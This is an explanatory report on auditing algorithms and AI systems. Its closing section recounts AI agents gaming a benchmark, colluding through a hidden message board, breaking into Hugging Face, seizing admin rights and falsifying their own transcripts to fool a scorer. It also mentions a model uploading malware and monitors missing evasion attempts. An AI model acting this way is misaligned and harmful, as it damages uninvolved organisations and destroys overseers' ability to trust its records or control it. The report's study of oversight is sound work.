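If the chain persuades the judge that high scorers make better managers, the applicant has to show that a fairer tool would have predicted managers' performance about as well. The obvious way is to build one, but few claimants have the computing power, training data and expertise to build a tool based on a large language model. Companies can also refuse to share their data or model by claiming they are trade secrets.

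Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose a way to show that a fairer model could exist, without building one. They measure a model's errors by its loss, which falls as its predictions improve, and its unfairness by the gap between two groups' average predictions. Plotting the lowest loss that models of a given size can achieve at each gap produces a curve called a Pareto frontier. A model on the curve can't become fairer without becoming less accurate. If the contested model lies above the curve, a less discriminatory alternative exists.

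Finding the curve for large models normally means training many of them. The researchers derived a formula for an upper bound on the lowest loss, which has roughly this form:

lowest loss at gap Δ ≤ B(N, D) + h(Δ)

Here N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of training examples. B falls as either grows, in a way that earlier research has measured, but h doesn't depend on them. As models get larger, the curve therefore moves down but keeps its shape. A claimant can trace the curve for small models by training each with a different penalty for unfairness. After repeating this at several small sizes, they can estimate how far down the curve for full-sized models would be.

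Suppose the best small models have a loss of 0.50 at a gap of 0.05, and the claimant estimates that full-sized models would have a loss 0.08 lower. A full-sized model with the same gap could then have a loss of 0.42. If the vendor's tool has a gap of 0.15 and a loss of 0.43, a tool of the same size could be both fairer and slightly more accurate.

The method needs as few as seven small models for a given computing budget. In simulations, the formula held even when some of its assumptions were false. But the experiments were small and used synthetic data, and Cen, Karthik and colleagues say they can't be certain how courts would receive such evidence. Even if it didn't settle the case, it might persuade a judge to order more disclosure. The method only eases the Catch-22, because the claimant would still need the model's approximate size, the amount of training data, and a small sample of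 that data.

Loss is also an imperfect measure of business need. If the vendor trained its tool on the careers of managers promoted in the 1990s, a low loss partly means that the tool reproduces that decade's promotion decisions well. A claimant has good reason to challenge that measure at the second step.

### The case for limits on disclosure

Companies have good reasons to want some limits on discovery. If an accusation alone were enough to open a company's records, the cost of discovery could force it to settle a weak case. The users behind the 20 million ChatGPT conversations in the publishers' lawsuit aren't parties to it, and removing their names may not protect their privacy. Trade secrets can be worth more than the damages at stake. Limits can also protect poorer claimants, whom a rich opponent could overwhelm with documents.

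These are mostly reasons to control how claimants see evidence, and a protective order or a neutral expert can deal with many of them. Claims about cost also need checking, because the company often chooses how to produce the evidence. In a case about software that Michigan used to accuse people of unemployment fraud, the state agency proposed printing its records screen by screen and scanning the pages. Lawyers for the defendants, who included the companies that built the software, said a single database query could extract the same data.

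Courts also depend on companies to say what records they have. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued over the use of pirated books to train AI models. Meta's representative testified that the company couldn't find evidence of what it had downloaded, but in April 2025 Meta produced a former employee's download logs. The authors learned of a database of internal approvals only because a document they received linked to it. The judge ruled in June 2025 that the training was fair use, mainly because the authors hadn't shown harm to the market for their books. That November the court allowed more discovery, and a claim about distributing the books was still going ahead in March 2026.

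The judge in the Houston teachers' case found a remedy that left the trade secrets protected. If a public agency bases important employment decisions on an algorithm too secret to satisfy constitutional due process, the judge reasoned, the remedy is to overturn the policy. The district then agreed to stop using unverifiable scores to dismiss teachers. This is an attractive solution for public bodies, but private employers such as the retail chain don't owe applicants due process under the Constitution.

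### Mobley v. Workday

The ongoing case closest to the hiring example concerns Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says its screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He could get that evidence without Workday, and it helped persuade the judge, Rita Lin, that automated screening was plausible. In July 2024 Lin ruled that he could sue Workday as an agent of the employers (Bloomberg Government, *Workday Loses Bid to Toss Bias Claims Over AI Hiring Tools*, 2024). In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward on behalf of a larger group. Workday replied that the order relied on "allegations, not evidence", according to KEYT. Lin again refused to dismiss discrimination claims in 2026 (Sellers,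 *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

The plaintiffs' case survived dismissal, but they did not get the evidence they wanted. According to Cen, Ismael and Zheng, the plaintiffs asked for data from bias tests of one tool, and Workday answered that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model", so no such data existed. The court accepted this answer, even though the plaintiffs pointed to a company fact sheet that described statistical testing for bias. Workday also withheld internal audits because its lawyers had directed them, and the court asked for further argument on whether it could. If companies can routinely withhold such audits, an auditor who works through the auditee's lawyers may produce a report that never reaches any outside forum.

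The records of who applied and how each application turned out were just as hard to get. Workday had the records on its servers but said they belonged to its customers, and the customers told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Workday did agree to provide training data for part of the tool, which can show what the tool learned from but not whom it rejected.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings. The company says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the more than 15,000 people who joined the age claim. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery doesn't include it. The company adds that the expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. Like State Farm, it says people at each employer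 made the decisions.

Workday's point about age could reflect a real weakness in the plaintiffs' case, the disputes over data, or both. Workday also argues, less convincingly, that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. But people join a case like this because employers turned them down, so they would report rejections from both groups even if the feature had a large effect. Measuring the effect would require comparing rejection rates among everyone who applied. Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

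## From finding to consequence

A lawsuit like Derek Mobley's is a slow and expensive way to change a hiring tool. Most audit findings never reach a judge and go instead to a company, a regulator, a journalist or a customer, who may not know what to do with them.

Suppose the auditor of the retail chain's tool reports that women score 3 points lower than men on average, and that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. This finding is correct but almost useless, because the city agency can't tell from it whether anyone has broken a rule, and the chain and the vendor can each blame the other. Without the cut-off score for interviews, nobody can work out how many women missed one. The vendor's engineers don't know what to change or how to tell whether a change has worked.

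### What a forum needs to know

A forum usually needs answers to five questions before it can act. Assume again that the hiring tool let through 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women, and that the auditor has traced the gap to how the tool treats career breaks.

| Question | A usable answer |
|---|---|
| Which rule or promise did someone break? | The vendor's promise that the tool does not disadvantage anyone because of their sex |
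| Who is responsible? | The vendor, for training the tool to mark down career breaks; the chain, for rejecting everyone below the cut-off unread |
| Whom did it harm, and how badly? | About 60 more women would have reached a recruiter last year if women had got through at the men's rate |
| What remedy would work? | The vendor retrains the tool to ignore career breaks, and recruiters read the applications it wrongly rejected |
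| How could anyone check? | The auditor runs last year's applications through the new version and compares the selection rates again |

Whether someone has broken a rule depends on which forum is judging. Under New York's hiring law, the gap isn't a violation, because the law requires an audit but not a good result. A court might accept the same figures as the first step in a discrimination claim, and the chain could treat them as grounds for ending its contract with the vendor.

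The figure of 60 women is enough for a regulator to judge how serious the problem is. It is much less useful for compensating anyone, because the tool rejected 760 women and the comparison doesn't show which of them would otherwise have passed.

The remedy needs care too, because the chain could equalize the two selection rates by rejecting another 60 men, without interviewing any more women. An auditor who reports only the ratio of these rates makes it easy for the chain to do this.

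Some forums can manage with less. Another retailer choosing between two vendors might simply buy the tool with the smaller gap.

### Correction by the company

Companies sometimes fix a fault because someone has published it. The best-measured example is Gender Shades, an audit by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. In May 2017 they tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. The photographs showed members of parliament, split roughly evenly between men and women and between lighter and darker skin. All three programs made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

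The researchers sent their paper to the companies in December 2017 without naming them in it, and published it with the names in February 2018. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference between each program's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
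|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, and the other two companies took just over six months. By then, the results for Amazon and Kairos were much closer to the audited companies' results before the audit than after it. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the audit made a difference. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may also have been improving, and two companies make a very small comparison group.

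Gender Shades had several advantages that most audits lack. The auditors could test the programs as paying customers, without asking for special access. They compared named competitors, so a company that did nothing risked looking worse than its rivals. The likely remedy, training on more varied photographs, also made the products more accurate overall. Anyone with the test photographs could check the result.

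Because the test could be repeated, the public did not have to rely on IBM's own figure. IBM reported that the new version of its program misclassified only 3.5% of darker-skinned women, but it had counted only the guesses the program was at least 99% sure of. The follow-up audit found 17%. Repeatability is also a weakness, because the paper contained enough detail for a company to rebuild the test and tune its program to it.

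The improvement did not necessarily carry over to other uses of the technology. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST examined 189 programs, including many that check whether two photographs show the same person. Some of the programs wrongly matched Asian and African-American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Better accuracy also could not satisfy people who objected to police using facial recognition at all. IBM left the market in June 2020, and Microsoft and Amazon at least temporarily stopped selling the technology to police, but only after mass protests over racial injustice.

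Facebook's civil rights audit shows how little can happen when criticism is harder to act on. Facebook commissioned the audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. In their 89-page final report, published in July 2020, the auditors called some of Facebook's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". The company's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised to adopt more, but not all, of their proposals. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that nobody had a way to enforce the changes. Facebook's critics also had no simple test they could rerun a year later to show whether it had improved.

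### Getting a system withdrawn

Some critics want an organisation to stop using a system rather than repair it. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 such campaigns, using news reports, court papers and other public records. In 24 of them, at least one organisation had abandoned the system.

The campaigns tended to pass through six phases, though not always in order. Critics discovered a system or a harm, gathered evidence, publicised it, and entered a dialogue with the system's owner. The owner or a public authority then made a decision. The final phase, which the researchers call "death", covers what happened after a system was withdrawn.

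Owners dropped most of the abandoned systems by choice. Large audits often contributed to these decisions, but publicity seems to have been at least as important. Oregon's human services department had spent four years on an algorithm for screening reports of child abuse. It decided to drop the tool about two weeks after the Associated Press published a critical story about a similar one, which had also prompted questions from a US senator. Some owners at first denied the problem. When a user posted harmful advice from a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, one of the charity's executives accused her of lying, then retracted the accusation after other users objected.

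Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that organisations used to make decisions about people, who often didn't know the systems existed. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were also easier to withdraw than software that other procedures depended on. The retail chain's hiring tool would be hard to withdraw because applicants can't see it and recruiters have no other way of sorting thousands of applications.

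These patterns are plausible, but the 40 cases can't show how often campaigns succeed. Johnson and colleagues deliberately chose cases with plenty of public documentation. That favours campaigns that attracted press coverage, so the study may exaggerate how much coverage matters. Owners may also have acted for reasons they never made public, such as cost.

Courts and government agencies could force an unwilling owner to act, but this took years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to win a settlement over an algorithm that had cut home care. When legislators were willing to ban a type of system, passing the law took much less time than litigation.

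Withdrawing a system usually did little for the people it had already harmed, and most owners did not review past decisions. The UK's exam boards were an exception, replacing school leavers' algorithmic grades with their teachers' assessments. Compensation was even rarer. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care an algorithm had cut, while hundreds of others got nothing. The organisation that developed the algorithm did not contribute to the payment.

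A vendor can also sell a product elsewhere after one client abandons it. A month after Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, software that predicted where crimes would happen, the company that made it renamed itself Geolitica. The company already had contracts with dozens of other US cities. If the retail chain drops its hiring tool, the vendor's other clients may never hear why.

### What follows a bad platform audit

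Regulators can act against any company that a law covers, without waiting for a scandal. Platform audits under the EU's Digital Services Act give them new findings every year, such as KPMG's negative conclusions about TikTok's feed.

A negative opinion doesn't bring an automatic penalty. The platform has a month to write an "audit implementation report" explaining how it will follow the auditor's recommendations. It can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and explains what it will do instead. The platform sends the audit and its implementation report to the European Commission and a national regulator, and must publish both within three months of receiving the audit. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but only after its own investigation finds a breach.

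In principle, this is close to Bovens's idea of accountability, because a company has to explain itself to a body that can impose consequences. But there is little public evidence that a negative opinion has led to a penalty. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, and against TikTok and Meta in the first half of 2024. The first audit reports came out late in 2024, so the Commission must have identified those cases, including the one that led to X's €120 million fine, without them. Auditors' evidence may have helped the Commission later.

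### An audit law with little effect

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits and assigns a regulator, yet it has had few visible consequences. Employers must publish a yearly audit and tell candidates that they use a covered tool, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a web page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

*Null Compliance*, a study by student investigators, found 18 audit reports and only 13 of these notices among 391 employers. When either is missing, outsiders can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or has decided the law doesn't cover its tool, and the study is named for this uncertainty.

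#### Deciding whether the law applies

Employers have this discretion because of how the city defines a covered tool. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), the tool must, among other things, "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, covering employers that rely on the tool's score alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions.

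The law covers the retail chain's tool as the chain now uses it, because recruiters never see applications below the cut-off. If the chain abolished the cut-off and told recruiters to give equal weight to the score, the CV and the applicant's availability, its lawyers could argue that the law no longer applied. Busy recruiters might still read the ranked list from the top and stop after the first 200 names, with much the same result for women. To prove that the score had more weight than the other two factors, the city would need evidence of how recruiters work, which it is unlikely to have if the chain never disclosed the tool.

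This discretion may also distort the published results. Nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.8, and employers with worse results may have been more likely to decide that the law didn't cover them. But about half the audits in the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues assembled had at least one result below 0.8, which suggests that such filtering was far from complete.

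#### The State Comptroller's review

The State Comptroller's staff examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide for employers, the staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city agency had found one.

The agency had particular trouble where employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. Those are the employers that a regulator most needs to find. Complaints couldn't make up for the missing disclosures, because applicants who don't know that software screened them don't know to complain. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller also criticised how the agency handled the complaints it received.

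The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI, DLA Piper and RiskTemplate all expect stricter enforcement, but all three advise employers on compliance and so have a commercial reason to predict it.

Better enforcement would produce more audits but not necessarily fairer tools, since an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3, keep using the tool, and still comply with the law. The penalties for violations are also small, at up to $500 for the first and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, although they can add up daily.

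Another forum, such as a court hearing a discrimination claim, might still use the published audit results. But New York leaves employers to judge whether the law covers their tools, and an employer that expects its results to be used as evidence against it has one more reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

### Who would act on a finding about a frontier model?

Suppose an outside auditor finds that a frontier developer's monitoring misses most attempts by its models to get around restrictions. In the United States in late 2026, it is hard to say which body would be required to act on that finding.

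#### California's incident rule

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to supplying a public forum. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers. But the law recognises only four kinds of incident:

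- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

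Claude Mythos 5's upload of malicious software to PyPI probably fits none of these. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and Anthropic's account doesn't describe the model deceiving the company. Anthropic published what had happened anyway, but another company could probably keep a similar incident quiet without breaking this rule. The auditor's discovery about monitoring wouldn't count as an incident either, because it concerns a weakness that hasn't yet caused harm.

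Another part of SB 53 may be more useful to auditors. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer had promised in its framework to review every monitoring alert within a day, an auditor who found thousands of unread alerts would have evidence of a breach. However, developers write their own frameworks and can make promises so vague that they are hard to break.

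#### State laws on third-party audits

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes how three states went further in 2026. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on several of them.

Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, and sets rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. California passed SB 813, which calls for a state agency to bring together working groups that will set standards for outside verifiers, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 only requires a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors, so a bill might follow in early 2027.

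The California and Virginia measures mostly concern who may audit and by what standards. They could improve the quality of findings but do much less to determine what happens after an unfavorable one. Illinois does more, since it combines audits with duties that a developer can fail to meet. Even there, an auditor will have to decide what counts as adequate protection against a catastrophe. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that researchers still struggle to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to, and that there is little agreement about the main risks.

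#### The White House accord

The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary commitments. An executive order in June 2026 encouraged developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). That would let officials see a model in time to object. But in September a group of organisations was still asking the administration, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), to publish its framework for reviewing models. They argued that Congress needed to see it before writing its own rules. Without seeing the framework, outsiders can't tell which findings would lead officials to act.

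On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should control and monitor their models, have an internal team check that the controls work, and have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

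That committee is a forum in Bovens's sense because it can question executives, and a board can dismiss them. But directors owe their duties chiefly to the company and its shareholders, and many of the people a frontier model might harm have no connection with either. The accord doesn't require anyone to show the auditor's report to the government or the public.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no way of holding a company liable. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) quotes the French lawyer Eric Barbry asking who would punish a company that ignored it. Barbry also thought that companies could not simply ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that mislead consumers, so a public promise might eventually give it something to enforce. But the commitments are so general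 that a breach would be hard to prove.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies will have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day.

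Stan (2026) reported on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the other dates is also odd, because companies will hire auditors up to a month before they have to settle the standards for the controls those auditors are supposed to check, and the board committees could hold their first meetings before any auditor has found anything. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Some companies might argue that they have already met it, since the accord accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had outside evaluators at work by November.

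The accord's text says it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time. Legislators who did so would need to add a criterion, a deadline for the audit, and someone outside the company with a duty to respond.

### Reports to read and reports to act on

Even a forum willing to act needs a report it can use, and different readers need different information. After an audit of a hiring tool, an applicant wants to know whether the tool affected them and what they can do about it. The vendor's engineers want examples of applications that the tool scored wrongly. A regulator needs names, dates, versions of the tool and enough data to withstand a challenge from the company's lawyers.

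New York's published audits suit none of these readers well. They consist mainly of tables of selection rates and ratios, which mean little to most applicants and don't give officials the underlying records. Cen and Alur point out that the city's rules don't settle how auditors should communicate technical results. The students in *Null Compliance* had trouble finding and using the information even though they were looking for it.

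Adding detail makes a report more useful to someone who has to act on it, but often harder to publish. A breakdown of results for a small group might identify individual applicants. A list of attacks that a company's monitors missed would help its engineers see what to fix, but also help anyone planning an attack.

One answer is to write two versions. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms can remove confidential information from the published audit, but regulators get the full text and the reasons for the removals. SB 53 makes less information about incidents public. Companies' reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the emergency services office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. In both cases officials can act on the details, but the public has to trust that they did. That trust is harder to justify when the only people who see the full version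 work for the company, as they may under the White House accord.

Secrecy can also be temporary. Security researchers commonly tell a company about a flaw privately and publish it after a fixed period, whether or not the company has fixed it. Buolamwini and Gebru did much the same with Gender Shades. The deadline gives the company time to act and a reason to do so promptly. A deadline works less well if the company can't fix the flaw quickly, since publication might then put people at risk.

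Much of what makes a report actionable isn't secret. Diakopoulos argues that strong audits state their thresholds and the limits of their data, and that sound methods leave a company less room to dispute what a finding means. The hiring tool's auditor could publish the criterion, the verdict, the share of blank forms, and which company has to make each change, while giving the applications and training records only to the regulator. The auditor could also publish the date of the next test, so that outsiders would notice if it didn't happen.

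## A worked case: the outside investigation of OpenAI's agents

In the summer of 2026, three investigators had the same four needs as the hiring tool's invented auditor, but they had only six days on site and a much more complicated event to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, with a detailed account of what they couldn't see or check. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

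### The incident

In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program using one specified weakness. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, which they used mostly to share ideas for cheating. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, describes this as the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish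 on their own.

### Access: seven questions and three visits

On 28 July METR published a framework for investigating incidents like this. The next day it agreed terms with OpenAI for a much narrower inquiry.

The investigators could ask which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI requested a seventh question, about whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was worth asking, but it was also the question most likely to shift some blame away from the company.

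OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week. The company has said that its agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The agreement excluded both, as well as the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned fixes.

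The original plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice, and the evidence improved a great deal each time.

| Visit | Transcripts available | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | The full record of messages arrived late on the last day, and the investigators could not draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | These covered only about 30% of the relevant activity |
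| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | These covered a little over 90% of activity on the message board |

The investigators discovered how much was missing from the transcripts by checking them against the message board. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and at first the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. After OpenAI supplied the larger set of transcripts, they repeated the test with 100 messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and probably the right agent for six more. With one message untraced, up to nearly 5% of all the messages could still have come from agents outside the set (at 95% confidence), a small gap by the standards of this field.

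OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. It chose the final set with a simple search for any agent that had used the message board, much as the investigators had proposed. An outsider can check a rule like this more easily because it doesn't depend on the company's view of which transcripts matter.

The investigators never got to use the model behind most of the attack, an unreleased research model whose copies made up about 95% of the agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution after the model had attacked another company, but it ruled out the most informative experiments, at least for the time being. The encrypted model still exists, so a later investigation could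 in principle run it under tight controls.

### Understanding: help from a model that took part

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Two million tokens is roughly 1.5 million words, which would take a person about 100 hours to read. The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. This used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI also let them use the model up to ten times as fast as the original limit allowed.

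The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and didn't always highlight the most important findings. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

More worryingly, the AI analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-looking description. The AI analyst's write-up didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst then suggested that the write-up was, if anything, too severe.

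Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the analysts were lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the transcripts it was reading were full of examples of agents helping each other. Having another developer's model read the transcripts too would have been a useful check, since two unrelated models are less likely to excuse the same behavior.

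Using AI to read the evidence also moved the bottleneck to the people who had to read the AI's reports. The investigators ran 12 searches across the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour. They had little time to read the results of the three searches on large joint projects, the agents' team structures, and attempts to evade security checks.

The investigators' timing estimates were easier to verify. The transcripts didn't record when each action took place, so the investigators estimated the times from clues such as an agent checking the clock. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 known times, one by one, and compared each with their estimate. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied 20 exact times as an outside check. The investigators had no comparable way to test the AI's summaries of why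 agents did things.

### Proof: false records and open questions

The auditor of the hiring tool can assume that the tool doesn't edit its own logs. In the OpenAI investigation, at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. An earlier search for deception had missed these entries, and the investigators learned of them only on their third visit. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, the public report would have treated these records as genuine.

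All the false entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. Judging by their written reasoning, the agents were trying to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. The investigators thought large-scale falsification was unlikely because they would have expected to see some intermediate cases, but they couldn't rule it out.

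The investigators also couldn't be sure that the messages were unaltered. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held the message board, and OpenAI didn't copy the messages until 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed anything important, but they couldn't check because they had no transcripts from those last days. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record what AI systems do as critical to security.

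The evidence that the agents worked together is very strong, because the messages and the transcripts are separate records and they match. The evidence that agents attacked Hugging Face is also strong, because Hugging Face has its own records. The exact number of attackers is less certain, since it depends on an AI model's classification of each transcript.

It is much harder to say why the agents did it. Wijk and colleagues give a plausible sequence in which agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found the message board while doing so, and then joined projects that other agents had started. The order of events fits this account. To test it, someone would have to run the agents again with one thing changed, and without the main model nobody could. Several causal questions therefore remain open:

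- Would the agents have attacked Hugging Face if every task had been possible?
- Did training make them treat requests from other agents as instructions? One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases, but the agreement didn't cover this.
- Did particular training runs reward behaviour of this kind?
- Would the filters that OpenAI had switched off for the test have stopped the attack? The investigators thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions, but did not assess this.

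The report's claims about motives come from the agents' chains of thought. Anthropic had to withdraw an explanation based on the same kind of evidence, partly because of what its researchers learned by replaying a key moment. Nobody has been able to do an equivalent replay with OpenAI's research model, so the claims about motives are best treated as well-documented hypotheses.

### The inquiry against METR's framework

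METR's framework sets a much higher standard. The table compares the August investigation with the questions and forms of access that it describes.

| What the framework asks for | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and in what conditions | Met | The report identifies two models and describes their tasks and instructions |
| Which safeguards were active | Partly met | The report says OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity filters, but the agreement excluded how well safeguards worked |
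| How the agents' reasoning developed | Met | The report describes this at length, though mostly through AI summaries |
| Whether agents tried to deceive people | Partly met | Searches found a few mild cases and could not rule out worse ones |
| Whether agents colluded | Met | Two separate records show it |
| Whether agents would have done worse things in other circumstances | Unmet | Outside the agreement |
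| Whether the incident was part of a wider pattern | Unmet | Outside the agreement |
| How training produced the behaviour | Unmet | Outside the agreement |
| Whether the planned fixes would address the cause | Unmet | Outside the agreement |
| Ability to run every model involved | Partly met | GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but the main model was not |
| Complete transcripts | Partly met | Nearly complete for one week, with almost nothing from before or after |
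| Interviews with staff | Met | The investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth |
| Ability to search the training data | Unmet | The investigators worked only with data that OpenAI selected and handed over |
| Tests that remove parts of the training data, for the most thorough inquiries | Unmet | These would require retraining a model |

The investigation gave a good account of what happened but a poor explanation of why. "Partly met" is a generous rating for the need to run the models, because the one model available accounted for only about 5% of the agents.

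The framework, as The Decoder reported it, allows for narrower first investigations, and the August report is an example. But no full investigation seems to have followed. In late November, Goyal and colleagues still called the August report the only external investigation of the incident. METR partly filled one gap in October, when it reported that its three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring had found new vulnerabilities. This bears on the safeguards that the July agreement left out.

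### What happened to the findings

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the broad scope and terms of the work. The private version quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' chains of thought word for word. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others, marking the paraphrases and noting where they were unsure of the meaning.

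The report opens with the same kind of promise about redactions as METR's report on its pilot, but this one covers only the seven questions. One of the redactions the report mentions removed details of how the main model was trained and used. Those details would matter a great deal to anyone asking about causes, which the investigators had agreed not to do.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, drawing partly on the outside investigation. OpenAI promised stronger isolation for agents under test, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* called such changes "the least that the company can do". It is hard to know how much the investigators influenced them, because OpenAI would surely have changed something after such a public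 attack. The planned fixes were also outside the agreement, so readers can't judge from the report whether they will work.

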